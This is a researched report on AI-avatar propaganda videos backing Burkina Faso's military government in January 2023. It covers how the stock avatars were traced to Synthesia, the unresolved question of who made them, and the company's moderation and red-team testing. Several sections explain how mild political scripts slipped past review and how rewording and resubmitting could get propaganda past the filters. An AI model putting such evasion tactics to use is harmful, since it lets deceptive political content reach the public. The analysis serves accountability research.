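# AI avatar videos supporting Burkina Faso's military government, January 2023

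## What the videos showed and how they spread

In January 2023, at least two videos circulated online in which AI avatars urged people to support the military government of Burkina Faso, in West Africa. AI avatars are on-screen figures, usually modelled on a filmed person, that speak whatever script a user types. Whoever made the videos used Synthesia, a commercial video service from London that companies mostly buy for staff training. The videos count as deepfakes, which are video, audio or images made or altered with AI to look or sound real. They are among the first known cases of off-the-shelf avatars in political propaganda.

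### Burkina Faso in January 2023

Burkina Faso had two coups in 2022. On 24 January Lieutenant Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba removed the elected president, Roch Marc Christian Kaboré, and on 30 September Captain Ibrahim Traoré, then 34, removed Damiba. Each officer accused his predecessor of failing to stop an Islamist insurgency that had begun around 2016. According to *Burkina Faso* (2022), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, groups linked to al-Qaeda and the Islamic State controlled much of the countryside by the time of the second coup, and some 1.5 million people, about 7% of the population, had fled to other parts of the country. Days before that coup, insurgents had destroyed a military-escorted supply convoy and killed dozens of soldiers and civilians.

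Traoré took the title of transition president and retained his predecessor's July 2024 deadline for elections, but no elections were held. In May 2024 the junta, a government of officers who took power by force, extended its rule by five years, according to a later edition of the briefing, the Congressional Research Service's *Burkina Faso* (2025).

Relations with France, the former colonial power, were collapsing as the videos appeared. About 400 French special forces were in the country to fight the insurgents. On 18 January 2023 the government suspended the accord that allowed them to operate there, and it gave them a month to leave. Two days later several hundred people protested against the French presence in Ouagadougou, the capital, where large adjoining banners showed Vladimir Putin and Traoré. A government spokesman defended the decision on national television on 23 January, and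 France agreed on 25 January to withdraw its troops.

Many observers expected Russia's Wagner Group, a private military company already working for the junta in neighbouring Mali, to fill the gap. VOA's *Burkina Faso Ends French Military Accord, Says It Will Defend Itself* (2023), a Reuters dispatch, reported that the government neither confirmed nor denied hiring Wagner. DW's *France to 'respect' Burkina Faso's request and pull troops* (2023) reported that the government had assured France it would not turn to the company, although a Wagner liaison team had already visited. Both accounts can be true, since the government could have reassured diplomats without issuing a public denial. *Oil on the Jihadi Fire* (2023), an analysis from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, concluded that as of late January there was no firm proof of Wagner involvement beyond words of support for the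 junta.

### How a customer made an avatar video

Long before any customer used an avatar, Synthesia hired an actor, who agreed to the use of their likeness, and filmed them reading a prepared text in front of a green screen. Software then learned from the footage how the actor's face moved during speech. The sound mattered too. Synthesia asks customers who film their own avatars for audio perfectly in sync with the video, because it uses the audio to train the algorithms that match the lip movement, according to its help page *How do I create a studio avatar*.

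The algorithms are neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Synthesia trains them to reproduce the look and movements of people in existing video, according to the company's *AI Research*. *Deepfakes Go Corporate*, an early description of the service, adds that much of the rendering relied on generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and a second classifies images as real or generated. Training adjusts the first network to produce images that the second classifies as real.

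A finished avatar of this kind went into the company's catalogue as a stock avatar, which many customers could use. A custom avatar belongs to the customer who ordered it and normally has the face of that customer or of someone who has given permission. In early 2023 the catalogue held more than 85 characters, according to The New York Times' *The People Onscreen Are Fake. The Disinformation Is Real* (2023). They had first names and costumes for common corporate jobs, such as a blazer for George, a hard hat for Carlo and a white lab coat for Samuel.

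Synthesia's customers made their videos in a web browser. Victor Riparbelli, the company's chief executive, told the visual-effects site fxguide, in *Deep neural rendering comes of age*, that they selected an avatar, typed the script and pressed "generate". A speech synthesiser turned the script into speech in a voice that was not the actor's, and the software generated images of the actor's face with matching expressions and lip movements. The video was ready in a few minutes and usually showed the avatar's head and shoulders, as in a video call. Subscriptions started at about $30 a month, and the avatars could speak in 120 languages and accents. The actor played no part at this stage, so customers could use an avatar of someone filmed once in a studio to make any number of videos of that person saying things they had never said.

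The avatars did not look fully human. Popular Science's *This fictitious news show is entirely produced by AI and deepfakes* examined the company's samples and propaganda clips from the same period, and found largely monotonous voices, stilted faces, delayed audio and eyes that blinked too slowly. Firms making routine training videos accepted these faults because the alternative was using a film crew.

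### The script and its speakers

Vice's *Someone Made AI Videos of ‘Americans’ Backing a Military Coup* (2023) is the fullest contemporary account of the Burkina Faso videos. In one of them, a female avatar greets the African people, "particularly" the Burkinabe (the people of Burkina Faso). It introduces itself as Alisha, a Pan-Africanist, meaning someone who believes in the solidarity of African peoples across borders and often of the diaspora too. It then appeals to Burkinabe solidarity and asks the population "to effectively support the authorities of the transition". The "transition" is the official term for the period of military rule, and its chief authority was Traoré, the transition president.

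The ending is more stirring, with the avatar calling on viewers to stay mobilised in the struggle and then saying, "Homeland or death. We shall overcome." Burkinabe viewers would have known the line in French as the slogan of Thomas Sankara, the revolutionary officer who ruled the country in the 1980s and whose memory is still powerful there.

In the second video, several avatars divide up or repeat the same script. ADF, a security magazine published by the US military's Africa Command, counted four more people in it. The New York Times recognised one of the speakers in the Burkina Faso footage as a stock avatar that Synthesia calls "Anna". It is unclear from the published accounts whether she is the figure named Alisha in the script.

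Vice and The New York Times quote the call to mobilise slightly differently. In Vice's version, people are to remain mobilised "by" the Burkinabe people in this struggle, while the Times has "behind" instead of "by" and calls the struggle "common". One reporter may have misheard a synthetic voice, or the maker may have typed the text twice with small changes. Either way, the Times seems to have worked from the footage and not from Vice's article, which has some bearing on a disagreement about the speakers' nationality.

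The avatars' performances were poor. ADF described stiff figures whose lips were out of sync with their words, and The New York Times described their speech as a "robotic monotone". According to ADF, the avatars also mispronounced "Burkina Faso" and "Burkinabe", even though the videos appealed to Burkinabe patriotism. The most likely cause is a speech synthesiser that could not handle unfamiliar names. The quoted lines are in English, although French was then the country's official language.

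The lines of the script that reporters quoted were mild. They contained no invented event, no insult, and no mention of France, Russia or even Traoré by name. *Oil on the Jihadi Fire* describes another piece of propaganda aimed at Burkina Faso that month, an animated clip that showed France as demons and a giant cobra, and Wagner as the good friend and saviour of Burkina Faso and Mali. That clip was obviously a cartoon, whereas the avatar videos used a fake speaker to deliver a bland message. Viewers were meant to believe that a real person cared enough about the junta's cause to record an appeal for it.

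### Whether the avatars claimed to be American

Accounts of the case often describe the speakers as Americans, but it is hard to establish that the avatars ever claimed to be. Vice put the word in quotation marks in its headline, but its article does not mention the speakers' nationality again. The New York Times was more definite, describing fictitious people "who described themselves as Americans". *News You Can Misuse*, a newsletter item that drew on the newspaper's reporting, went further and referred to synthetic characters "who claim to be U.S. citizens". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1091* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, refers more cautiously to "apparent American pan-Africanists", and the only report attached to it is Vice's. ADF mentions a "diverse group of people" without specifying their nationality.

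Only one of the two independent sources, the New York Times, says the avatars themselves claimed to be American. It may well be right, since its reporters appear to have heard the footage, and the line could be in a part of the script that neither outlet printed. But Vice printed Alisha's introduction, the obvious place for such a line, and there the avatar gives a name and a political creed but no nationality. Reporters could also have inferred the nationality from accents, or from the captions people added when they shared the videos. Without a full transcript, the claim rests on one newspaper's paraphrase, and it is safer to say that audiences and journalists took the avatars for Americans.

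If an avatar did claim to be American, the script contained a falsehood that a reader could have caught just by reading it. If not, the quoted words were ordinary political advocacy, apart from the speaker's made-up identity.

### From WhatsApp to Facebook and Twitter

The earliest known trace of the videos is on WhatsApp. The two people known by name to have posted them publicly both said they came from there, but neither could say where they came from before that. WhatsApp chats are private, so outsiders cannot look up who first sent a video or how many people forwarded it.

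Ibrahima Maiga posted the version with several avatars on Facebook on 23 January, the same day the government defended its break with France on television. Maiga described himself as a Sahelian political scientist from Burkina Faso (the Sahel is the dry belt south of the Sahara) and had posted in support of the new regime before. He told Vice that he had found the video on WhatsApp and had not known that it was made with an AI program. The post disappeared shortly after Vice contacted him, and he appears to have deleted it. His explanation is plausible, since many people share videos they agree with without examining them, but his word is the only evidence for it. The video was already circulating when he found it, so the date of his post is only the latest possible date for it.

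In 2025, African Insider quoted a Burkinabe communication specialist, who asked to remain anonymous for safety reasons, as saying that a US-based activist of the same name, Ibrahima Maiga, led the junta's online propaganda unit. If this is the same man, he was later much closer to the government than a casual supporter would be. But the allegation comes from one unnamed source more than two years after the January 2023 videos, and it is not evidence that he helped make them.

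The other known sharer, Lauren Blanchard, an African affairs specialist at the US Congressional Research Service, expressed no sympathy for the military government. She posted one of the videos on Twitter the same week, saying that it had been circulating on WhatsApp and that she did not know who had made it. Her post brought the video to a much wider audience on Twitter, where some users blamed Wagner without evidence. Vice then traced the footage to Synthesia, and the company banned the user responsible.

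ADF later wrote that pro-junta activists in Burkina Faso had spread the videos across Facebook, WhatsApp and Twitter. This fits what Vice found about Maiga's politics in the case of Facebook, though he may not have been in the country. It doesn't fit the one documented case of wide sharing on Twitter, which began when an analyst in the United States asked where the video had come from. Some viewers there therefore saw it as a curiosity and had been warned that its origin was unknown.

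No total view count has surfaced for either video. Vice gave none for the Facebook post before it disappeared, and there is no public count of the WhatsApp forwards. There is also no record of how many viewers were in Burkina Faso, the audience the script addressed.

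## Finding out what the videos were and who made them

Journalists identified the software behind the videos within days of the first known posts. Much less is known about who made or ordered them. When the AI Incident Database added the case in June 2025, its entry still listed the source as unidentified. An investigator can trace a face on the screen to the program that generated it, but thousands of customers may have used that program, and only the company can see which of them typed the script.

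### How Graphika recognised two stock avatars

The best record of how investigators identify a stock avatar comes from another case. In late 2022 Graphika, a company that researches online disinformation, was following accounts linked to Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese influence operation (an organised attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it) that it had been exposing since 2019. The accounts posted two videos from "Wolf News", an outlet that probably did not exist. One attacked the US government's record on gun violence, and the other stressed the importance of cooperation between China and the United States to the world economy. Like earlier Spamouflage videos, they used stock images, borrowed news footage and a robotic English voice-over, but the two newsreaders, a man and a woman, were new.

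According to Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It* (2023), the analysts first took the newsreaders for paid actors. This was a reasonable guess, because in 2021 they had studied an unconnected operation in Pakistan that used commercial script readers to present fake news reports. They then tried reverse image search, which looks online for matches to a submitted picture. They found the same two faces in a wide range of marketing videos that had nothing to do with China, in languages including Arabic, Romanian and Spanish. The woman was promoting a consulting company based in India. The man was advertising freight-broker services and introduced himself by saying, "Hello, my name is Mr. Cruise. And I'm an avatar."

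The analysts found both faces in the catalogue of stock avatars on Synthesia's website, the woman under the name "Anna" and the man under the name "Jason". This supported what the freight advert had suggested, that the speakers were avatars. The adverts alone did not rule out actors, since the same actor might work for both a freight broker and a propagandist.

Graphika concluded that the newsreaders were "almost certainly" Synthesia's avatars. A little doubt was reasonable, because each stock avatar is based on a real actor, who could in principle have recorded the lines in person. Riparbelli, Synthesia's chief executive, removed that doubt when he told The New York Times that the customers behind the videos had violated the company's terms and that it had suspended their accounts.

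Graphika linked Wolf News to China through the accounts that distributed the videos, rather than through any of this evidence. Five accounts posted the videos between 22 and 30 November 2022, and at least two more, apparently from the same pro-Chinese network, reshared the posts. Graphika had years of experience with the network and could recognise its habits. It attributed the videos to the operation but did not name a person or agency in charge of it in its report.

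### What identified the Burkina Faso videos

Vice identified the software used in the Burkina Faso videos before Graphika published its findings on 7 February 2023. One of the avatars also appears in a video on Synthesia's YouTube channel about how the company creates avatars. In that video, the avatar recites a line about content moderators who make it "impossible to spread misinformation" with the product.

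Synthesia then confirmed the match. Riparbelli told Vice that the videos breached the terms of service and that the company had "identified and banned the user in question". This is stronger evidence than a familiar face, because Synthesia could check its own records and had nothing to gain from admitting that a propagandist had been its customer. The Record's *Deepfake news anchors spread Chinese propaganda on social media* also mentions the confirmation, but The Record was probably relying on what Synthesia had told Vice, since the company had not answered its questions about the Wolf News case.

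Riparbelli referred to several videos and one user. If his wording was precise, a single account made both versions, and it is unlikely that an admirer of the first video copied its script to make the second.

Reverse image search works well on stock avatars because many customers can hire the same face, so it also appears in adverts, training courses and the company's catalogue. If the maker of the Burkina Faso videos had ordered a custom avatar and used it only once, a search would probably have found nothing. That result would have been ambiguous, because a search for a real person with few photographs online also finds nothing. Investigators would then have had to rely on faults such as stiff faces and badly timed lip movements, which become rarer as the software improves. Synthesia could still have checked its records, but only if somebody had suspected that the videos were made with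 its product.

A custom avatar would have been harder to recognise as synthetic. But once investigators recognised it, its face might have led them to the customer or to someone who knew the customer, a lead that stock avatars don't provide.

A shared stock avatar is also poor evidence of a shared author. "Anna" appeared both as a newsreader for Wolf News and in an appeal for support for Burkina Faso's government. Synthesia had attracted more than 30,000 users, according to The Times' *Deepfake newsreaders pump out pro-China news* (2023), and had about 85 stock avatars. Even if each user had used only one avatar, each avatar would have had about 350 users on average. Others also used the software for political videos. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 487* concerns Synthesia newsreaders in a video about Venezuela's economy. Graphika did not attribute the Burkina Faso videos to Spamouflage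 and wrote only that "unidentified actors" had used the same tools.

### The candidates

*Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022) sorts the evidence for attribution into three types. Microsoft's *MTAC Attribution Model for Influence* (2024), which borrows this scheme, lists them as technical, behavioural and contextual. Roughly, technical evidence is digital traces such as login addresses, behavioural evidence is how the people or accounts involved operate, and contextual evidence is the message and the interests it serves. Graphika had a good deal of behavioural evidence about Wolf News, but in the Burkina Faso case the posts could be traced only as far as private WhatsApp chats. Synthesia did not share the technical evidence, so outsiders were left with contextual evidence, which fits several candidates.

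The Twitter users who blamed Wagner had no evidence, as Vice noted, but their suspicion was understandable. With French troops leaving, Russia had an obvious interest in a friendly government in Burkina Faso, and Russian propaganda was common there. In a 2024 report, the Africa Center for Strategic Studies counted at least eight Kremlin-linked influence campaigns in the country. ADF cited the report in 2025 and added that some of the efforts there and in neighbouring countries could be linked to Wagner.

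All of this makes Wagner a reasonable suspect, but none of it concerns these videos. Vice found it unclear whether Wagner had ever generated videos of this kind. The quoted lines of the script don't mention Russia, but this is only slight evidence against Wagner's involvement, since a covert operation might well avoid naming its sponsor.

Supporters of the junta are the other obvious candidates. ADF's *Concern grows as deepfakes spread misinformation* (2023) reports that pro-junta activists in Burkina Faso spread the videos, but it does not identify who made them. The AI Incident Database lists a "Pro-Ibrahim Traoré information ecosystem" and "unknown actors" among the alleged users of the software, but its entry is based only on Vice's article, which does not identify the maker either.

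The message suits a supporter, and almost any enthusiast with a bank card could have afforded the subscription. The choice of English and the uncorrected mispronunciations of names are harder to explain, since the software offered many other languages. The maker may have lived abroad and spoken English, or may have chosen it because the speakers were supposed to look like foreign admirers. Tracy Harwood, a professor of digital culture at De Montfort University, told Vice that the videos "totally smack of keyboard warriors" working far from the action. Her impression of their style fits the mistakes well, but a careless professional could have made them too.

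The government or a contractor working for it could also have ordered the videos. *The "masters of perception"* (Andrzejewski, 2023) describes how the Israeli company Percepto International ran a campaign against the International Committee of the Red Cross in Burkina Faso in 2020, presumably at the request of an earlier Burkinabe government. RSF's *Smear campaign targets three journalists in Burkina Faso and two French journalists* traces attacks on reporters to bogus news sites affiliated with the Pan-African Group for Trade and Investment. Neither case has any known link to the avatar videos, but they show that Wagner and a lone enthusiast were not the only possibilities.

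Guessing a video's origin from its politics is risky. HumAngle's *The Deepfakes Moving Africa Carry European Fingerprints* examined seven deepfakes from a new wave in 2025 and found signs of a European origin, although their strongly anti-Western, pan-African praise of Traoré had suggested an African one. The investigators traced the earliest uploads to three YouTube channels, noticed that the channels' descriptions opened with the same phrase, and analysed the language of the videos' metadata. They could do this because a YouTube upload has a date, a channel and a description, all of which a video forwarded on WhatsApp lacks.

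The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) has no known analysis of the January 2023 videos. The Burkina Faso chapter of its regional study, *The Disinformation Landscape in West Africa and Beyond* (le Roux and Knight, 2023), is about the growth of pro-Russian sentiment on Facebook.

### What Synthesia's records could prove

Synthesia was the only organisation known to have technical evidence about the maker. Riparbelli declined to tell Vice who the maker was, and also declined to give The New York Times information about the Wolf News customers. Neither article gives a reason. He may not have known the maker's name, since a company can "identify" a user by finding their account and still have only an email address and whatever name the customer typed in.

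A subscription service normally keeps billing details, login times and IP addresses, and Synthesia would also have had the scripts, at least when it generated the videos. With those records, the company could have answered several questions that remain open. The full script would show whether any avatar claimed to be American. The generation date would show how long the videos had existed before the first known Facebook post on 23 January. Other videos from the same account, or other accounts using the same bank card, would help show whether the videos were a single experiment or part of a campaign.

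The records would be much weaker evidence of who was responsible. A customer can give a false name, borrow a card and connect through a server in another country. Even an account holder who gives accurate details may be a freelancer or an agency protecting a client. Percepto's name on an invoice, for example, would not have revealed who had hired it for its campaign. A login from Ouagadougou would not prove that the junta ordered the videos, nor would one from Russia prove that Wagner did. Synthesia also could not know who first sent the finished files to a WhatsApp group.

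Stricter Chinese rules on customer records took effect in January 2023. They require companies offering deepfake services to obtain their users' real identities, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *AI deepfake news anchors found in pro-China footage on social media* (2023). A similar rule in Britain would have made it harder to use a false name, but it would not have revealed a client behind the account. It would also have required every harmless customer to prove their identity, and a government could demand those records to find its critics.

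### Whether the company should have named the user

The argument for disclosure is partly that a ban is weak, because a banned customer can open an account with a competitor that has no way of recognising them. A ban also leaves the public with rumours about Wagner that only the company can test. Hybrid CoE's *Attribution of information influence operations is broken*, a summary of Pamment and Smith's study, quotes their argument that holders of proprietary evidence need capable open-source researchers if they want the public to see their attributions as objective. Pamment and Smith say this requires a commitment to sharing information. Microsoft's model allows such cooperation, since its analysts mostly use public material but can add data from platforms in limited circumstances.

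There are also arguments against Synthesia naming the customer. A breach of the terms of service is not a crime, and the quoted script was mild. Data protection law limits what a British company may publish about an individual customer. If the maker had used someone else's name or card, Synthesia could have seriously harmed an innocent person by accusing them of producing propaganda for a military government during an armed conflict. A company that names one customer for political speech will also find it harder to refuse when a government asks for the name of a dissident.

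These objections are strong reasons not to publish a name, but they hardly apply to most of what Synthesia knew. The company could have released the complete script, the date of generation and the number of videos from the account without identifying anyone. It could have given more sensitive details, such as the country of login and any linked accounts, to researchers or to Facebook's owner, Meta, in confidence. Those details might not have revealed the client, but researchers could have used them to test the Wagner theory and look for other videos by the same maker. The public statements about the case contain none of these details.

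## Stopping a propaganda script before the video is made

Synthesia's terms of service already barred "political" content before the videos were made, according to *News You Can Misuse*, and the company said it checked everything its customers produced. Synthesia also claimed in its publicity that it was "impossible" to spread disinformation with its product, but the Burkina Faso script still got through.

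Months earlier, Synthesia had described its checks to Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator. Ofcom's *Call for evidence* (2022), open from July to September that year, asked how online services dealt with harmful material. Synthesia replied that it screened all content internally before customers received it, using software to handle the volume and its own moderators to judge context. Stock avatars had tighter limits to protect the actors behind them. Customers could not use these avatars for content about politics, religion or race, or to share first-person experiences.

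Moderation at the point of creation means checking a script against the rules before the software generates the video. Social networks mostly act after publication, when people may already have copied the video. The earlier check suits this case because nobody could recall the files once they were circulating on WhatsApp.

### Riparbelli's defence

Synthesia banned the user but would not name them. Riparbelli told Vice that the scripts contained no explicit language and "require deep contextual understanding of the subject matter". He added that no system would ever be perfect and that the company would keep improving its own.

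He had a point about software, because the quoted lines were mild enough to pass a filter looking for obscenities, threats or the names of politicians. "Transition" is a harmless word in most corporate videos, and only someone who knew the country would connect it with a junta. Moderators also have less to go on than later investigators, who can see which accounts posted the video.

But Synthesia's rule only required a moderator to notice that the script was political, not to work out who was behind it or whether Traoré deserved support. Someone who had never heard of Burkina Faso could have noticed that from "support the authorities", "struggle" and "Homeland or death". Riparbelli's defence therefore explains why software would miss the script much better than why a human reader would, and it is unclear whether a human ever read it. Synthesia had tens of thousands of customers and, according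 to *News You Can Misuse*, four people monitoring violations.

Alexandru Voica, the company's head of corporate affairs, was later franker. He said in an AFP report, published by The Star as *They sold their likeness to AI platforms* (2025), that a few videos had slipped through partly because of "a gap in our enforcement". The gap concerned propaganda, exaggerated claims and material that was accurate but polarising. He dated the lapse to "three years ago", so he may also have been thinking of Wolf News.

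### How the rules changed

The limits on news probably began in February 2023. Synthesia wrote in *Launching a new framework for Responsible Practices for Synthetic media* (2024) that it had decided to restrict news-like content to customers whose credentials it had verified. It also asked customers with political or religious messages to use a custom avatar. The page is dated June 2024, but it says that the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, launched an industry framework that same week. Leibowicz and Cardona (2024), in *From Principles to Practices*, date that launch to February 2023. Synthesia may have revised the text since, so the month is not certain.

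Synthesia's *Navigating the complexities of content moderation* (2024) says the company restricted news, and political content with stock avatars, in response to Graphika's findings and The New York Times' coverage of them. Those findings were mainly about Wolf News, which used fake newsreaders, so a limit on news was an obvious response. The Burkina Faso videos had embarrassed the company a few weeks before the restrictions, and the newspaper covered them in the same article. They may have added to the pressure, but none of the company's announcements mentions them. Synthesia had told Ofcom in 2022 that stock avatars were already off limits for political content, so perhaps the company tightened the wording or the enforcement in 2023.

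By March 2024, Synthesia had "a complete ban on the creation of news content for non-corporate customers", according to its *Preparing for the global elections cycle of 2024 and beyond* (2024). People with custom avatars could still use them to express political opinions. In July, Voica told GZERO Media (2024) that only news organisations with an enterprise subscription, the plan for large customers, could make news videos.

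Voica (2024) announced in *Introducing new guidelines for political content on Synthesia* that, from 10 October 2024, political content would require both an enterprise account and a custom avatar. Synthesia verifies the identity of enterprise customers, and Voica argued that a custom avatar would also show viewers who was behind a message. Until then, individuals could have made an avatar of themselves on a cheaper plan and used it to talk about politics. The change would have made no difference to the Burkina Faso videos, because their maker used stock avatars, which the rules had already excluded from political content.

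Since then the company has loosened some of its controls. It acknowledged in *New security, privacy, and product policy updates for Synthesia 3.0* (Voica, 2026) that its early safeguards were deliberately strict and had blocked some harmless videos. Custom avatars, which include faces that customers design with AI, now have "a more relaxed set of rules". Customers can also edit and resubmit a rejected video, where previously they could lose the whole project.

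### The 2023 script under the rules of December 2026

The script opens with a greeting to the African people, which no rule forbids. The first problem is that the avatar calls itself Alisha and a Pan-Africanist. Synthesia's *Platform Integrity* prohibits a stock avatar from stating any opinion, or from expressing preferences or experiences as its own. Pan-Africanism is a political belief, so the introduction should fail moderation.

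The next line, an appeal to support "the authorities of the transition", should fail too. In *Political Content*, a help page for Synthesia's customers, Diaz-Gomes tells anyone using a stock avatar to avoid advocating political positions. Asking a population to support its government is advocacy, even if the script doesn't name the government.

The call to "remain mobilised" in "this struggle" is more ambiguous. A charity fighting malaria might use the same words, so software that scored each sentence separately could reasonably pass it, though a person reading the whole script would have little doubt about its meaning.

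The closing slogan, "Homeland or death. We shall overcome", is the easiest line to judge. Diaz-Gomes tells customers not to quote nationalistic or patriotic slogans without a clear educational context, and this script has none. A moderator could apply this rule without recognising the slogan as Sankara's.

A stock avatar should therefore be refused for three reasons. The shorter rule of 2022 should have produced the same result, so the improvement is that moderators and customers now have more precise instructions. Some of those instructions could help a patient propagandist. Diaz-Gomes suggests replacing "John Doe is one of the greatest leaders in history" with "John Doe is commonly regarded as one of the country's great leaders", which is acceptable from any avatar. The sentence would still praise Traoré if his name were used, although the customer would have to keep the rest of the script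 neutral and verifiable. Customers can find such wording more easily by trial and error because they can edit and resubmit scripts, though Farley warns in *Guide to Content Moderation* that Synthesia may suspend those who repeatedly submit rejected content.

### What a verified customer could still make

An enterprise customer with a custom avatar has far more freedom and, according to Diaz-Gomes, can endorse a party or candidate, criticise politicians and publish information about a coming election. One approved example is a call to vote against the fictional Purple Party. Diaz-Gomes explains in *Media Reporting (News)* that enterprise customers can also report on current events, provided they don't use a stock avatar.

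The avatar no longer needs a real person's face. Synthesia's *Synthetic Avatars* offers presenters that the company generates from a customer's brief on gender, age range, ethnicity, clothes and hair. They are ready within seven days, and Synthesia lists "light-touch moderation" among their benefits. The October 2024 rule allowed political content only with avatars modelled on a consenting person, and an earlier version of the help pages kept that limit (Diaz-Gomes, *Disagreeable Content*). The current political rules also accept synthetic avatars. This undermines one of Voica's original arguments, because an invented face doesn't identify anyone, so viewers may not know who the customer is, although Synthesia does.

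Such a customer could probably endorse Traoré openly in an organisation's own name. Using an invented admirer called Alisha would be riskier, because Synthesia's *Acceptable Use Policy* forbids all customers from using the service for propaganda or disinformation campaigns, and the company advises against presenting a synthetic avatar as a real person. Its political rules also prohibit support for undermining democratic processes, and a moderator might apply that rule to an appeal on behalf of officers who had seized power.

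All of these objections depend on facts outside the script. To someone who doesn't know how the authorities came to power, a request to support them could look like civic encouragement. Riparbelli's argument about context is much stronger here than it was in 2023. Once a customer is allowed to talk about politics, the moderator can't refuse a script because of its subject and has to judge who is speaking and why.

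Verification helps with the first of these questions, but it would not reveal a client working through an agency. The rule is therefore better at excluding a lone enthusiast with a $30 subscription than a well-funded influence operation.

### What the moderation figures measure

Synthesia's automated tools reviewed about 11.58 million pieces of content in 2025 and removed 841,957 (7.3%), according to *Why we're partnering with Cinder* (Voica, 2026). (Cinder supplies moderation software.) In 2024 the tools removed 314,403 out of 6.56 million (4.8%). The removal rate may have risen because the software got better at finding violations, because it became too strict, or because customers submitted worse material, and the totals alone aren't enough to tell which.

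Voica gives two different totals for human review in 2025. One passage says that manual review "handled" 382,792 items, while another says that 441,086 items reached human review, down from 792,586 in 2024. Both passages give 70,272 manual removals. Perhaps the other 58,294 items entered the queue but never received a completed review, although Voica does not say so. Appeals can't account for the whole difference, since there were only 12,450. The larger total is the one to compare with 2024, because Voica makes that comparison himself. It implies a fall of 44%, compared with 52% for the smaller total. On either total, people checked far fewer items in 2025 than in 2024, while the software checked far more.

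Synthesia terminated 787 accounts for repeated violations, roughly one for every 1,160 removals. Bans like the one in the Burkina Faso case are therefore rare. That may be reasonable, since many customers break a rule by accident, but it also makes removals a poor guide to how many people are trying to make propaganda.

Customers won about 31% of their appeals in 2025. In 2024, they won 21.5% of just over 5,500 appeals, according to Voica's *Introducing Futuresafe, our new responsible creation report* (2025). The successful appeals confirm that the system blocks a good deal of legitimate work, and a stricter filter would presumably block more. These percentages are not error rates for all removals, because customers who believe they were wronged are the most likely to appeal.

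These figures cover only what the system caught, so they don't show how much propaganda gets through. A video that the system wrongly approved is counted the same way as a harmless training course. About 10.7 million items remained after the automated removals. If one in 100,000 of those had been covert propaganda (a rate invented for illustration), there would have been about 107 such items, and every published figure would be the same. To estimate the real number, people who know the countries concerned would have to review a random sample of approved videos again.

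Examples of difficult decisions would also help. Leibowicz and Cardona urge companies to document how they handle "gray zone" content, but doubt that voluntary commitments will be enough to get them to do it. The examples they credit to Synthesia concern sexual health and cryptocurrency. An account of how the Burkina Faso script passed review would have been more useful for judging political moderation.

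### Outside tests

The most detailed test was one Synthesia commissioned in 2024. Two investigators from Risky Business Solutions spent a month trying to get forbidden videos past the system, including polarising, news-like political material. One was a former analyst at the US National Security Agency and the other a veteran of US Air Force influence operations. Synthesia reported that it had blocked all the political videos, but that a slightly altered video with false claims about COVID-19 got through. The software had flagged that video, but a human moderator approved it by mistake. Adding more human reviewers would not necessarily have prevented this mistake.

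In October 2024 the company said it would take part in an exercise organised by the US standards body NIST and the non-profit Humane Intelligence, in which outsiders would test its moderation. In May 2025 Voica wrote that this and other assessments had "affirmed the strength and effectiveness" of the company's practices. He gave neither the number of attempts nor the success rate, so his statement is weak evidence of how well the moderation handles political scripts.

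The Belgian public broadcaster RTBF tried several AI video tools in 2026 for an investigation into online scams. By Voica's account, Synthesia refused to make political propaganda, racist content, investment scams or deepfakes of people who had not consented, while several competitors made all four. The Next Web's *Synthesia partners with Cinder to scale moderation before a frame renders* (2026) repeats this result but adds neither the scripts nor the number of attempts. Blocking crude propaganda is an achievement if other companies don't manage it. But the Burkina Faso script was mild, so only a test with similarly mild scripts would show whether Synthesia has closed the gap that Voica described.

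### The actors' consent

The actors who agree to become stock avatars don't approve each script, so the company's rules are supposed to protect them. Farley explains that customers must use a custom avatar to express opinions because the actors might disagree with them. When moderation fails, an actor can appear to endorse a government they have never thought about.

This happened to Connor Yeates, a British actor and model. The Star reports that he had a three-year contract with Synthesia worth €4,600 when his likeness appeared in videos promoting Traoré. AFP interviewed actors who had licensed their faces to other companies. Adam Coy, in New York, received $1,000 for a year's use of his face and voice, under a contract that excluded only pornography, alcohol and tobacco. His avatar later claimed to come from the future and predicted disasters. Simon Lee, a South Korean actor, found his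 likeness in videos promoting dubious health cures and said his contract prevented him from having them removed.

Alyssa Malchiodi, a business lawyer, told AFP that many of her clients had not fully understood what they were signing. She warned against contracts that grant broad, perpetual and irrevocable rights. The American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, advises members to have a clear contract before they license a name, face or voice. This advice is useful before signing, but it can't do much for an actor whose avatar is already in the catalogue.

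An actor who objects after a video is made can complain under Synthesia's *Content Integrity Policy*. The company first checks whether the video is still available from its own service, then usually asks the customer to respond, and may remove the video if it breaks the rules. It cannot guarantee removal from other sites, where customers are expected to publish. According to Farley's *Synthesia Video Licensing*, customers may post stock-avatar videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok as long as they don't pay to promote them. In the Burkina Faso case, deleting Synthesia's copy would not have removed the copies on WhatsApp.

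British actors may eventually have stronger remedies. Their union, Equity, plans to take coordinated legal action against companies that use members' likenesses without consent and to send them mass requests for personal data, according to Digital Watch's *UK actors’ union demands rights as AI uses performers’ likenesses without consent*. A stock-avatar actor would have a more complicated claim because they agreed to the avatar itself. The dispute would be over whether a particular video went beyond what their contract allowed.

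The published accounts of the Burkina Faso videos mention no action by a regulator. Ofcom's exchange with Synthesia came before the videos appeared, as part of the preparation for Britain's Online Safety Bill, which was not yet law in January 2023. Ofcom described the bill as covering search engines and services that host user-generated content. That description fits Facebook and Twitter more easily than a company that makes videos for customers to publish elsewhere.

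## Judging what cheap synthetic propaganda achieves

How much a lapse in moderation matters depends on the effect of the resulting video. Accounts of synthetic propaganda often don't distinguish between what a video costs, how many people see it, whether they believe it, and whether it changes what they think or do. But a cheap video may reach no one, and even a popular one may appeal mostly to people who already agreed with it.

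### The Burkina Faso videos

Only the cost of producing the January 2023 videos is reasonably clear. Synthesia's cheapest plan was about $30 a month, and one month's subscription could have covered both versions. This estimate uses the list price because nobody has published the maker's bill. Someone also had to get the videos into WhatsApp groups, and how much time or money that took is unknown.

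There are no view totals, and there is little evidence of whether viewers believed the videos. If Ibrahima Maiga did not know that the video he posted was made with AI, it deceived at least one politically engaged person from Burkina Faso. But many Twitter users first saw it in a post that questioned its origin.

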